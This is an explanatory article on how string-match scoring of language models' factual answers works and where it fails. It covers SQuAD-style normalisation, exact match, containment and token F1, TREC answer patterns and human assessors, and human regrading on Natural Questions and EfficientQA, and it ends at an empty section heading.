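# Scoring factual knowledge by string matching: how it works and where it goes wrong

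## How string-match scoring works and the two ways it errs

String-match scoring grades a language model's answers to factual questions by comparing them with stored text. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, stores one or more reference answers for each question. A program gives credit if the model's text agrees with a reference answer under some fixed rule. Some reference answers may be aliases, meaning other names or spellings for the same thing, such as "FBI" for "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Researchers usually report the share of questions that earn credit, and many readers take that share as a measure of how many facts the model knows.

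People score answers by string matching because it is cheap, fast and easy to reproduce. Human graders are reliable but slow and costly, as *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) notes, whereas a matching script of a few dozen lines marks thousands of answers in seconds and gives the same score every time. The script also needs no second model, unlike an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct), which requires a model call for each answer and can change its verdict between runs.

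Answer patterns, which are regular expressions that a person writes to accept several wordings, go back to the TREC question-answering track of 1999. Most of the rules evaluators use today come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, where each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph and the answer is a stretch of words from that paragraph. Benchmarks that ask a model to answer from memory adopted SQuAD's scoring. Evaluators still use it on recent models. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) scores Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by exact match on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, and *BOS Summary* (2026) applies SQuAD's rules to QuAC, a benchmark of questions in conversation.

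### The clean-up

Nobody wants to mark "york." wrong because the reference answer is "York". So the program first cleans both strings, a step that evaluators call normalisation. The original paper, *SQuAD* (2016), has one sentence on this: its metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The full procedure is in the code. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0*, a copy on the model-sharing site of that name, does four things in this order to the response and to every reference answer:

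1. It puts all letters in lower case.
2. It deletes every punctuation mark.
3. It replaces the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
4. It collapses runs of spaces into one and trims the ends.

These four steps harmlessly turn "The University of York." into "university of york", but small choices in them change which answers match. The script deletes punctuation without adding a space, so "F.B.I." becomes "fbi" and matches "FBI", but "York/Leeds" becomes the single word "yorkleeds". *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of reasoning over several passages, replaces every character except unaccented letters, digits and spaces with a space. Under that rule, "F.B.I." becomes "f b i" and no longer matches "FBI", and "São Paulo" becomes "s o paulo".

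Removing articles can make an incomplete answer count as correct. "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the program treats the letter as an article, so an answer of just "vitamin" gets full marks. Other languages need their own list of words to remove. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart of SQuAD, removes ten, including "le", "la", "aux" and "une". The clean-up also doesn't handle different ways of writing the same answer. Human testers for *Quasar* (2017), a benchmark of trivia questions, lost marks for entering "0" where the reference answer was "zero".

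Cleaning can leave a reference answer empty. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, removed a question from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, whose only reference answer was a closing bracket. A program that searches each response for the cleaned reference would have marked every model right, because every response contains the empty string. The SQuAD script would have given credit only for an empty response, because it discards empty references and treats a question with none left as unanswerable.

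### Four scoring rules

Write $r$ for the response, $A$ for the list of reference answers and $N(x)$ for a string after clean-up. Exact match gives credit only if the whole cleaned response equals a cleaned reference answer:

$$\text{EM}(r,A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}[\,N(r)=N(a)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Containment, which many papers call substring match, gives credit if a cleaned reference answer appears anywhere in the cleaned response:

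$$\text{Containment}(r,A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}[\,N(a)\text{ appears in }N(r)\,]$$

The remaining two rules count words, or tokens. Let $|r|$ and $|a|$ be the number of words in each cleaned string and $o(r,a)$ the number of words they share. Token recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, and token precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer.

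$$\text{Recall}(r,a)=\frac{o(r,a)}{|a|}\qquad \text{Precision}(r,a)=\frac{o(r,a)}{|r|}$$

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which simplifies to

$$F_1(r,a)=\frac{2\,o(r,a)}{|r|+|a|}$$

The simplified form makes the length penalty plain: every extra word in the response enlarges the denominator, whether or not the word is true.

When a question has several reference answers, the program scores the response against each one and keeps the highest score, since any of them is acceptable. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) defines both exact match and F1 as this maximum. It also describes splitting each answer into a *set* of words, whereas SQuAD's code counts repeated words. For the response "New York, New York" and the reference "New York", SQuAD's method gives an F1 of 0.67, while using sets gives 1.

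Containment came into use because models answer in sentences, which can fail exact match even when they are correct. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) added it in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* after noticing this problem in models without instruction training. One such model, MPT-7B, scored 3.45% by exact match and 30.35% by containment when it was given only the question. With one worked example in the prompt, the scores were 28.85% and 29.85%, so nearly all of the original gap came from the format of the answers.

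Different variants of containment can give different scores. Some programs compare characters, so that "york" counts as present in "yorkshire", and others require whole words. Some also give credit if the response appears inside the reference answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested the effect of this reverse check on 35,821 questions. Without it, the accuracy of a small Llama model fell from 37.68% to 36.20%, while a version trained with the paper's method lost only 0.31 points. The choice of variant therefore changed the gap between the two systems by more than a percentage point.

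A score's name does not reliably indicate its matching rule. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* stores a two-way containment score under the name "acc_em", and *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a "string exact match" that also accepts substrings.

### One question, five responses

Suppose a benchmark asks where the actress Judi Dench was born and lists one reference answer, "York". The table shows how each rule scores five made-up responses after SQuAD's clean-up.

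| Response | True answer? | Exact match | Containment | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| She was born in York, England. | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| New York | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Not York but Leeds | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Heworth | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Dench was born in Heworth, a district of York about a mile north-east of the centre. The last response is therefore more precise than the reference answer, but every rule scores it zero.

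Token F1 scores the wrong city well above the correct sentence. "New York" shares one word with the reference and has one extra word, so it gets $2/(2+1)=0.67$. The sentence shares the same word but is six words long, so it gets $2/(6+1)=0.29$. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct sentence also accepts both wrong answers. SQuAD's data show how little a score of 0.67 can mean. The SQuAD paper measured human performance by scoring one person's answer against the other people's, and humans got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which also scores 0.67.

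If the reference answer is "York", containment accepts the wrong responses "New York" and "Not York but Leeds". Requiring whole-word matches would reject "Yorkshire" but still accept both of these, because "York" is a complete word in each. Token recall has the same problem, since for a one-word reference answer it is the same test as whole-word containment. Token recall and token F1 also ignore word order, so with the longer reference "Milan beat Turin", both give full marks to "Turin beat Milan".

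An evaluator could fix the score in the last row by adding "Heworth" to the reference list. It is harder to decide whether to add "England", which is a true answer to the question as worded but hardly the intended one. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with a question about Dan Wickline's birthplace. The stored answer was "Norwalk, California", but "Norwalk" and "California" were each defensible, so they changed the question to ask for the city and state.

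### False acceptance and false rejection

A scoring rule can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong response scored as correct, and a false rejection is a correct response scored as wrong. In the table, three of the five responses are correct. Exact match makes two false rejections (the sentence and "Heworth") and no false acceptances, so its score is one out of five. Containment makes one false rejection and two false acceptances, so its score is four out of five.

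The errors offset each other in the total. Over $n$ questions,

$$\text{reported accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=\frac{\text{false acceptances}-\text{false rejections}}{n}$$

so a benchmark score can land close to the truth while many of the individual marks are wrong. That matters to anyone who uses the marks question by question, for instance to sort facts into those a model knows and those it does not.

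How often each error happens depends on the data, and measuring it takes human judgment or a better automatic grader. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had annotators judge 141 short answers from two models, of which 115 were correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. Measured accuracy was therefore 82% according to the annotators, 48% under exact match and 70% under containment. Twenty-six wrong answers are too few to estimate the false acceptance rate reliably, but on short answers of this kind, both rules erred mostly by rejecting correct answers.

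*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* also found that string matching rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones, using whole-word matching in both directions. For its untuned models, the string rule accepted 74.73% of answers, while a grader that compared meaning accepted 79.75%. In 5.47% of cases only the string rule rejected the answer, and in 0.45% only the string rule accepted it. For example, it rejected "GDR" where the answer was "East Germany" and accepted "Latin" where the answer was "Medieval Latin". The meaning-based grader was also automatic, but it agreed with human reviewers on 359 of 360 answers in a check.

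Aliases are the usual fix for false rejection. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a stored answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model that writes "F.B.I." or "the Federal Bureau of Investigations (FBI)". Without an alias, "F.B.I." fails every rule. The longer form passes containment by characters, but a whole-word rule would reject this correct answer because of the extra "s". With "FBI" as an alias, both forms pass containment.

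Paraphrase is harder, because nobody can list every way of saying a phrase. Sekharan and colleagues quote a SQuAD question whose three references all contain the words "round trip through all sites in Milan", and two of the references also limit the total length to 10 km. The response "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" means the same but scores zero on exact match and containment. Its token F1 is 0.57, lower than the score for "New York" above. Such cases can change which model ranks higher. By exact match, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 86.66 to 85.21. When an LLM judge gave partial or full credit for meaning, Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67. No person checked the judge's scores, so this is weak evidence about which model answers better, but it shows that the models' order depended on the scoring rule.

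### Mentioning, asserting and using a fact

Suppose the rule works as intended and finds "York" in the response. People draw three different conclusions from such a match, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim a match supports is that the string appeared in the answer, ignoring differences removed by clean-up. But the string can appear for reasons that have little to do with what the model has stored, for example because it was in the prompt. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied conversations in which a user tells the model the right answer after it makes a mistake. On two of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B repeated the user's string word for word in 70% to 91% of the answers that changed from wrong to right.

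A string match does not prove that the response asserts the fact, because a response can mention the answer while denying it. Tran's matcher gave credit for whole-word containment, and he warns that it accepts "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is Edward Hopper. Mistral-7B was prone to this because it tends to restate the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, sometimes only to reject it. Tran took questions that the model had already got wrong twice and had the user supply the correct answer, either as a plain statement or as a note from a retrieved document. By string matching, Mistral then answered correctly 72% of the time after the plain statement and 71% after the note. When a language model graded the full answers, the figures were 55% and 25%.

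The errors here lean the opposite way from those in the short answers above because these responses are longer. A longer response can mention a name without asserting it, which a one-word response can't do. A response can also assert a correct answer without containing the target string, as "Heworth" does for a birthplace.

The strongest conclusion from a match is that the model can use the fact in answers and inferences that go beyond repeating its wording, which researchers call knowledge integration. A match on a direct question gives little evidence of this, and some benchmarks deliberately don't test it. Yuan and colleagues, for example, built theirs from single facts to separate recall from reasoning. A model might complete "Judi Dench was born in" with "York" but fail to name her when asked for an actress from York, or answer wrongly when asked whether she was born north or south of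 Birmingham. The answers to those questions are "Judi Dench" and "north", so a program that searches for "York" cannot score either one.

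## The TREC question-answering track: answer patterns and human assessors

In 1999, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) added a question-answering track, which produced the earliest large set of human marks against which people could check a string-matching rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises TREC, a yearly series of evaluations of search systems. Systems in earlier TREC tasks returned whole documents, but in the new track, part of the eighth conference (TREC-8), they had to return a short piece of text that answered the question.

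Participants and NIST's assessors supplied most of the 200 questions. Two had no answer in the document collection, according to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002), which left 198 to score. Twenty-five organisations submitted 41 runs, a run being one system's full set of responses. A run could include up to five ranked responses per question, each at most 50 bytes (about eight words) or, in a separate category, 250 bytes. A question scored 1 if the first response was correct, 1/2 if the first correct response was second, and so on down to 1/5.

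### How the assessors judged

Three assessors judged the responses to each question. Each question had an average of 191.6 responses, according to NIST's slide *Judging Answer Strings*. The assessors first had two hours of training, including four practice questions with invented answers.

The assessors judged responses by their meaning, under rules that Voorhees and Tice (2000) of NIST report in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*. A response that listed several names was wrong even if it included the right one, since a system could otherwise gain credit by listing every candidate. A response also needed the right units, so "500" was wrong where the answer was "$500". The test had one question about the height of the Matterhorn and another about the height of its replica at Disneyland, and the right answer to one was wrong for the other.

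String rules do badly on the first two of these. Containment accepts any list that includes the right name. SQuAD's clean-up deletes the dollar sign, so even exact match treats "500" and "$500" as the same answer. A matching program does score the two Matterhorns correctly, but only because their heights are different numbers.

Even with shared rules and training, the assessors disagreed on 6% of the responses. One question asked when French revolutionaries stormed the Bastille. Some assessors accepted "July 14" without the year, some accepted "1789" without the day, and all of them accepted the full date. For Harry Truman's birthplace, some required "Lamar, Missouri" and others accepted "Missouri".

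The six per cent disagreement rate is low partly because most responses were plainly wrong, and the assessors easily agreed on those. Voorhees and Tice therefore also measured overlap, the number of responses that all three assessors accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted. The mean was 0.641, so on average at least one assessor rejected more than a third of the responses that another had accepted.

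That much disagreement could have made a system's rank depend on who marked it. To check, the organisers compared the official ranking of the runs, which drew on all three assessors, with rankings that used only one assessor per question. They measured the similarity with Kendall's tau. Take every pair of runs and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$. With $n$ runs,

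$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averaged 0.956. The 41 runs make 820 pairs, so switching to a single assessor reversed about 18 pairs on average. Assessors who disagreed about individual answers still ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

### Scoring new answers without assessors

Developers wanted to keep using the questions after the conference, when there were no assessors to mark their new responses. Reusing judgments is easy in document search, because each document has an identifier and a program can look up whether an assessor judged it relevant. Voorhees and Tice point out that answers have no such identifier. In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues counted 35,684 different strings among the 37,927 responses that the TREC-8 assessors marked. A new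 system will nearly always produce strings that nobody has judged, and a program then has to determine whether their differences from the judged strings matter.

Joel Martin and Chris Lankester, whose team from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Ottawa took part in TREC-8, used a program that credited a new response if it contained a whole string the assessors had accepted. They wanted a lower bound on a system's score, so the program was never supposed to credit a wrong answer. Capitalization was one difficulty. For the question of which country produces the most tungsten, the assessors accepted "China" but rejected "china", and a program that puts everything in lower case would treat the two as the same. Martin and Lankester did not report how often their program agreed with the assessors.

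Breck and colleagues did report this for their own program, Qaviar, in 2000. They worked at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and wanted a score they could compute every day while building a question-answering system. Qaviar deletes very common words such as "in" and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "fishermen" and "fisherman" count as the same word. It then computes token recall and accepts a response if its recall against any reference answer is above a threshold.

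One question asked who coined the term El Niño. The reference answer was "Peruvian fishermen", which becomes the two stems "peru" and "fisherman". The response "Fisherman: They called it El Niño" contains one of them, so its recall is 1/2. The team thought it reasonable to leave precision out of the score for TREC, because the byte limits kept responses roughly the same length, but expected to need it once lengths varied.

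An annotator who had not worked on any of the systems wrote the reference answers for all 198 questions. She averaged 1.4 different answers per question and 1.25 wordings per answer, and the wordings averaged 2.2 words after the deletions. With answers that short, recall is nearly always 0, 1/2 or 1. The table, calculated from Breck and colleagues' counts, compares Qaviar's verdicts on the 37,927 responses with the assessors' at three thresholds.

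| Qaviar accepts a response if recall is | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Share of all responses accepted | Agreement with assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.25 | 2,125 | 372 | 19.8% | 93.4% |
| above 0.50 | 726 | 1,119 | 14.2% | 95.1% |
| exactly 1 | 548 | 1,289 | 13.3% | 95.2% |

The assessors accepted 15.2% of responses. Qaviar accepts 4.6 points more than that at the 25% threshold and slightly less at the other two. Most of the change between the 25% and 50% thresholds comes from responses with a recall of about one half, which pass at 25% but fail at 50%. The assessors had accepted 747 of these and rejected 1,399.

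The paper reports that at the 25% threshold, Qaviar accepted 6.6% of the incorrect responses and rejected 6.4% of the correct ones. Because incorrect responses outnumbered correct ones by more than five to one, these similar rates produced nearly six false acceptances for every false rejection. Of the responses that Qaviar credited, 28% were wrong.

The headline figure, agreement of 93% to 95%, also owes a lot to the number of bad responses. A program that rejected everything would have agreed with the assessors 85% of the time. (The paper puts this at 78%, but its own counts give 85%.)

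Qaviar did better at ranking systems. Its ranking of the 41 runs had a tau of 0.920 with the official one, which means it reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs, against about 18 for a single human assessor. But the annotator looked at the systems' responses and the assessors' verdicts when she wrote the reference answers, so Qaviar's judgments were not independent of the assessors'. Breck and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended Qaviar for daily development work within one team, not for a contest between teams.

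### Where word matching failed

The MITRE team drew a random sample of 990 responses and looked at the 72 on which Qaviar and the assessor disagreed. They thought the assessor was arguably wrong in 7 cases and found 27 too close to call. Qaviar was wrong in the other 38, and half of those errors involved numbers.

Numbers are hard to match because the same quantity can be written in many ways. "10%", "10 percent" and "ten percent" should all match, and "ten thirty" could be a time or a price. Sometimes a different number should also be accepted. If the reference answer is "1.4 billion", a response of "1.39 billion" deserves credit, but a program that compares words treats the two figures as unrelated.

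Names also caused trouble. Against the reference "Abraham Lincoln", the responses "Abraham" and "Lincoln" both have a recall of 1/2, although most people would accept only the surname. Some close calls involved responses that contained part of the right name by accident. For example, one question asked who had fired Maria Ybarra from her job with the San Diego council, and the answer was Bruce Henderson. A system returned a passage about her dismissal that mentioned "Jim Sills, Henderson's top assistant", and the assessor marked it wrong.

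Breck and colleagues also listed problems that no threshold would fix. George Washington was born in Virginia, in the United States and on Earth, but only the first is a useful answer. "IN", the postal code for Indiana, is a correct answer to "Where is South Bend?", but a program that lowercases the text and then removes common words will delete it. Their list also included negation and word order, which token recall ignores.

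Questions that begin with "why" were even harder to score this way. The assessors accepted two explanations of why David Koresh, the leader of a religious sect, asked the FBI for a typewriter. In one he wanted to "record" his revelations, and in the other he was "writing" them. An annotator could add both verbs to the reference answer, but the next system might use "chronicle" or "transcribe".

### Answer patterns

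NIST's own solution was the answer pattern, a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of strings). A program accepts a response if it matches one of the question's patterns. NIST distributes the patterns and a scoring script on its *Question Answering Collections* page, where it calls the patterns a "partial solution" to the problem of judging unseen strings.

The pattern writers worked from responses that the assessors had already judged. According to the notes that NIST distributes with the 2004 patterns, the writer of a pattern for a list question began with NIST's own answers, changed them to fit the responses that assessors had scored as correct, and added variants as "or" options, so that one pattern covered all the wordings of an answer.

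A pattern can handle some of the cases that plain string matching gets wrong. `\$500` requires the dollar sign, and `10 ?%|(10|ten) percent` accepts the common ways of writing that percentage. But whoever writes the pattern has to settle in advance the points on which the assessors disagreed. Suppose the pattern for Truman's birthplace is `Lamar|Missouri`, where the bar means "or". It accepts both answers that divided the assessors, but it also wrongly accepts "Independence, Missouri", where Truman grew up. The narrower pattern `Lamar` avoids that error but rejects "Missouri", which some assessors had allowed.

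Pattern matching also doesn't check whether a system had any grounds for its answer. NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* records that from the following year's track, TREC-9, each response had to come with a supporting document. Assessors then had a third verdict, "unsupported", for a correct string when a reader couldn't recognise from the document that it was correct. NIST published a strict score that counted these responses as wrong and a lenient score that counted them as right. Its pattern script could not separate supported from unsupported answers, because the answer string is the same in both cases.

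In an example from *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005), a system answers "Jack Johnson" when asked for the first black heavyweight champion. The answer is true, but the document the system cites says only that Joe Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson allowed near the title. A reader who knew nothing about boxing could not get the answer from that sentence.

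This happened often with systems that found an answer on the web and then looked for a supporting document in TREC's collection. One such system, which Lin had helped to build, could not find a supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. A score that ignores support could therefore be a third too high. Whether that is an error depends on the test's purpose. Lin notes that support is part of TREC's definition of the task and matters less elsewhere. Benchmarks that test what a language model can answer from memory don't usually require a document.

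### Systems outside the pool

Lin compared pattern scores with the assessors' official scores for two later years of the track. By TREC 2002, a system gave only one response per question, and it had to be "nothing more or less than an answer" (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*). When Lin ranked the runs by patterns alone, the tau with the official ranking was 0.820 for 2002 and 0.807 for 2003. Both figures are below the 0.9 that NIST aims for and well below Qaviar's 0.920 on TREC-8, but the runs, questions and task were different, so the comparison doesn't show that word recall is the better method.

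Many researchers also used a stricter test, in which an answer had to match the pattern and come with a supporting document that NIST's assessors had accepted for the question. For 2002, the tau between the strict and official rankings was 0.817. Lin found that the strict score put 192 of 2,211 pairs of runs in the wrong order. In most of these pairs the official scores were so close that the order meant little, but in 38 they differed by more than 0.05, the gap that Voorhees had found necessary for a confident comparison.

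All of those runs had taken part in the original evaluation, but Lin's main argument concerns runs that had not. NIST compiled both the patterns and the document lists by pooling the participants' responses, and a later system can find a correct answer in a document that no participant cited. The pools were shallow because each system gave only one response per question. The 2002 lists averaged 3.95 documents per question, and Lin found many other relevant documents just by browsing the collection.

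Lin tested this in two ways. For the first 100 questions of 2002, a person searched the collection by hand and extracted a correct answer to each. Such a run ought to score close to 1.0, but it scored 0.53 on the strict test. Then, for every real run, he deleted the documents that only that run's organisation had contributed and scored the run again, as if the organisation had never taken part. All the scores fell. The best run of 2003 dropped from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have moved it from first place to seventh.

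Comparing two new runs with each other was no more reliable. When Lin removed the contributions of both runs in a pair, the strict score for 2002 put 230 pairs in the wrong order, and 48 of those pairs had official scores more than 0.05 apart. In the worst case, the run that scored lower was ahead by 0.254 in the official scores.

These experiments removed documents and left the patterns unchanged, so the size of the drops reflects the effect of the document lists. Lin's case against the patterns is less direct. He observes that they often reject correct answers as well as accepting unsupported ones, and that they came from the same process as the document lists, so a new system is at a disadvantage if it words an answer in a way no participant had. He did not measure the size of this disadvantage.

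One remedy he discusses is to start from the known answer and search the collection for documents that might support it. For the question of which volcano destroyed Pompeii, only 28 documents contain both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius", few enough for a person to read. The method works less well for quantities. The collection has at least two different heights for Mount Everest, and nobody can list in advance every figure journalists have printed for Nigeria's population.

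### Old patterns, new models

Language models are newcomers in Lin's sense, since none of them contributed to the pools of 2002. The patterns are used to score them through CuratedTREC, a cleaned-up version of the TREC questions that Baudiš and Šedivý (2015) presented in *Modeling of the Question Answering Task in the YodaQA System*. They took questions and patterns from the 2001 and 2002 tracks, added questions that internet users had asked an earlier version of their system, removed ambiguous and outdated ones, and updated the patterns to match current facts or Wikipedia's phrasing. They warned that patterns still had many shortcomings, such as with quantities in varying formats and units, which had also caused half of Qaviar's clear errors.

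Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared these patterns with human judgments in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They ran seven models on 444 questions from the 2002 part of CuratedTREC. Most of the models searched the original collection of about a million news articles before answering. OpenAI's language model InstructGPT answered from memory, once with only the question in its prompt and once with worked examples added. Two annotators judged all 1,872 distinct answers, and a third decided the 150 they disagreed on.

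On average, the models' accuracy was 9.9 points lower when scored with the patterns than when judged by humans. The patterns ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. In the same authors' regrading of Natural Questions, exact match agreed much less well with the human ranking. The patterns therefore still rejected many correct answers from the new models, but did so fairly evenly across them.

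The best system from TREC 2002, an older, heavily hand-engineered statistical program, has an accuracy of 88.1% on these questions. It beat all seven newer models when answers were scored by pattern matching, but both versions of InstructGPT beat it when annotators judged the answers, by 1.9 points with the question alone and by 2.9 with the examples.

The annotators judged only the newer models' answers, so the old system's 88.1% appears to be a pattern score, and human assessors might have scored it higher. But the old system was in the 2002 pool, and its correct answers were among those used to create the original patterns. Leads of two or three points are too small to show which side is better when the two were scored by different methods.

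## Natural Questions: what human regrading found

After TREC, much of the research on open-domain question answering, in which a system gets a question and no passage, moved to Natural Questions (NQ), and scoring went from answer patterns back to plain strings. Google took the questions from its users' searches, and annotators marked the words on a Wikipedia page that answered each one. Researchers later made an open version by keeping the questions with answers of up to five tokens and discarding the pages, so a system has to search for the answer or produce it from memory.

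An answer is scored as correct if it exactly matches a reference answer after SQuAD's clean-up. Five annotators marked each test question, but they often chose the same words, so the average question has fewer than two different reference answers. There are so few because the annotators were asked to mark an answer on one page, not to list every way of giving it. One might mark "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but neither had any reason to write "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov". A system that answers without the page can also give a correct answer that the annotators never saw. For a question about Beijing's former name, the reference answers include "Peking" but not the older "Jicheng".

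### The EfficientQA competition

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held EfficientQA, a contest for question-answering systems that fit into limited disk space. The organisers scored the entries by exact match on new test questions, collected the same way as those in NQ, and then sent the leading systems' answers to human raters. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports the raters' findings.

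Three raters judged each answer. Each rater worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, decided whether it could have more than one answer, and then chose a label. "Definitely correct" meant correct under the usual reading of the question, "possibly correct" meant correct under some reading, and "definitely incorrect" covered everything else. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters chose that label, and as possibly correct if at least two chose either "definitely correct" or "possibly correct". For questions such as "who won the last season of bake-off", raters had to assume that someone could have asked at any time since the web began, and to label answers "possibly correct" if they were right only at some dates.

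The raters judged 13% of the answers that matched no reference to be definitely correct and another 17% to be possibly correct, about 30% in all. Pooling the eight systems' scores gives higher figures, at least 18% definitely correct and 38% definitely or possibly correct. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The table shows four of the systems. Its last two columns give relative gains over exact match, so Microsoft's 11.8-point rise from 54.00 to 65.80 is a gain of 21.9%.

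| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Definitely or possibly correct | Gain, definitely | Gain, definitely or possibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 | 78.12 | 21.9% | 44.7% |
| Facebook Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 | 79.88 | 25.0% | 48.2% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.44 | 39.40 | 47.37 | 17.8% | 41.7% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06 | 42.23 | 54.95 | 31.7% | 71.4% |

Microsoft's and Facebook's systems competed without a size limit, while NAVER's and UCLNLP-FB's had to fit into 500 megabytes. In both pairs, the system that was ahead on exact match fell behind when people marked the answers. NAVER's system gained far more from human marking than UCLNLP-FB's, which may be because they found answers differently. NAVER's system read passages and copied out an answer. UCLNLP-FB's stored millions of question-answer pairs, looked for the stored question most like the new one, and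 returned its answer. In a sample of 100 questions it got 50 wrong, 47 of them because it had retrieved the wrong question. The answer to a different question is seldom a correct answer worded differently, so raters had fewer answers to mark correct that exact match had rejected.

Min and colleagues studied answers that exact match had rejected but human raters had labelled definitely or possibly correct, taking 50 questions for each label. Among the definitely correct answers, 60% meant the same as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE". The possibly correct ones were more mixed. One question asked when Naruto, the hero of a Japanese animated series, found out about his teacher's death. The reference answer was the title of an episode, and a system had given the date it was broadcast. Another question asked who goes to the Big 12 championship game, a college football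 match whose teams change from year to year.

The raters also disagreed with each other and made mistakes. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct and 76.7% on whether it was possibly correct. Asked to judge "Pittsburgh Steelers" as an answer to who has the most Super Bowl rings, the three raters gave it three different labels. They also accepted "some 185 billion years ago" as a possibly correct date for rocks on the sea floor, though that is more than ten times the age of the universe.

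Min and colleagues therefore treat "definitely correct" as the main score. They also separately analyzed the 51.5% of questions that no rater had called ambiguous and for which most of the original annotators had found a short answer. On these questions, also counting "possibly correct" answers made much less difference. It raised the score of Facebook's Hybrid from 82.65 to 85.59, about 3 points, compared with 12.5 on all the questions. The order of the systems hardly changed.

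### Adding names from a knowledge base

If most of the missed answers mean the same as the reference, a longer list of references might catch them without human raters. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) tried this in *What's in a Name?*. Their opening example is an NQ question about who runs Apple. The only reference answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a model that answered "Tim Cook" got no credit.

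Si and colleagues look up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and other named things, and add every alias stored there. For "Sun Life Stadium", a football stadium near Miami, this adds "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Pro Player Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". They then rescored one system on three benchmarks. The system retrieves Wikipedia passages and picks a stretch of text from them as its answer. Its scores on SQuAD are so low because they used that benchmark without its paragraphs.

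| Benchmark | Reference answers with aliases in the database | Average answers per question, before and after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 71.6% | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 88.0% | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 32.2% | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

The gain is largest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, because 93% of its answers are named things. But the aliases behind this 4.8-point gain came from Wikipedia and had already been released with TriviaQA. In a separate comparison, Freebase's aliases raised the score by only 2.4 points.

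Si and colleagues point out that anyone can raise a score by accepting more strings, so they checked 50 answers per benchmark that had changed from wrong to right. They agreed with the change in 145 of the 150 cases. One they couldn't settle was "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good", because the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan" and Chaka Khan was the band's vocalist.

They also trained the system on the longer lists. During training, a retrieved passage counts as a good example if it contains a reference answer, so adding the aliases turns a passage that uses one of the stadium's older names from a bad example into a good one. This raised exact match on NQ from 34.9 to 35.8 even when scored against the original references. On the same basis, the score rose by 0.1 points on TriviaQA and fell from 18.9 to 18.3 on SQuAD.

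The fall came from bad aliases. In samples of 50 newly accepted training passages, 48 were correct for NQ, 41 for TriviaQA and only 31 for SQuAD. One question asked which French city a torch relay started in, and the database listed "France" as an alias of "Paris". Another asked for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, "the people's club", and the database listed "Everton F.C.", which is another name for the club but doesn't answer a question about its nickname.

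A knowledge base also has no aliases for a phrase, and seldom any for a number or a date. That may be why using 13 answers per question added only 1.5 points on NQ, while the EfficientQA raters added about ten points on average. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions were different. A list of aliases also goes out of date once its source is no longer updated. Google closed Freebase in 2016, the year Sun Life Stadium became Hard Rock Stadium, and the aliases that Si and colleagues give don't include the new name.

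### Twelve models and 301 questions

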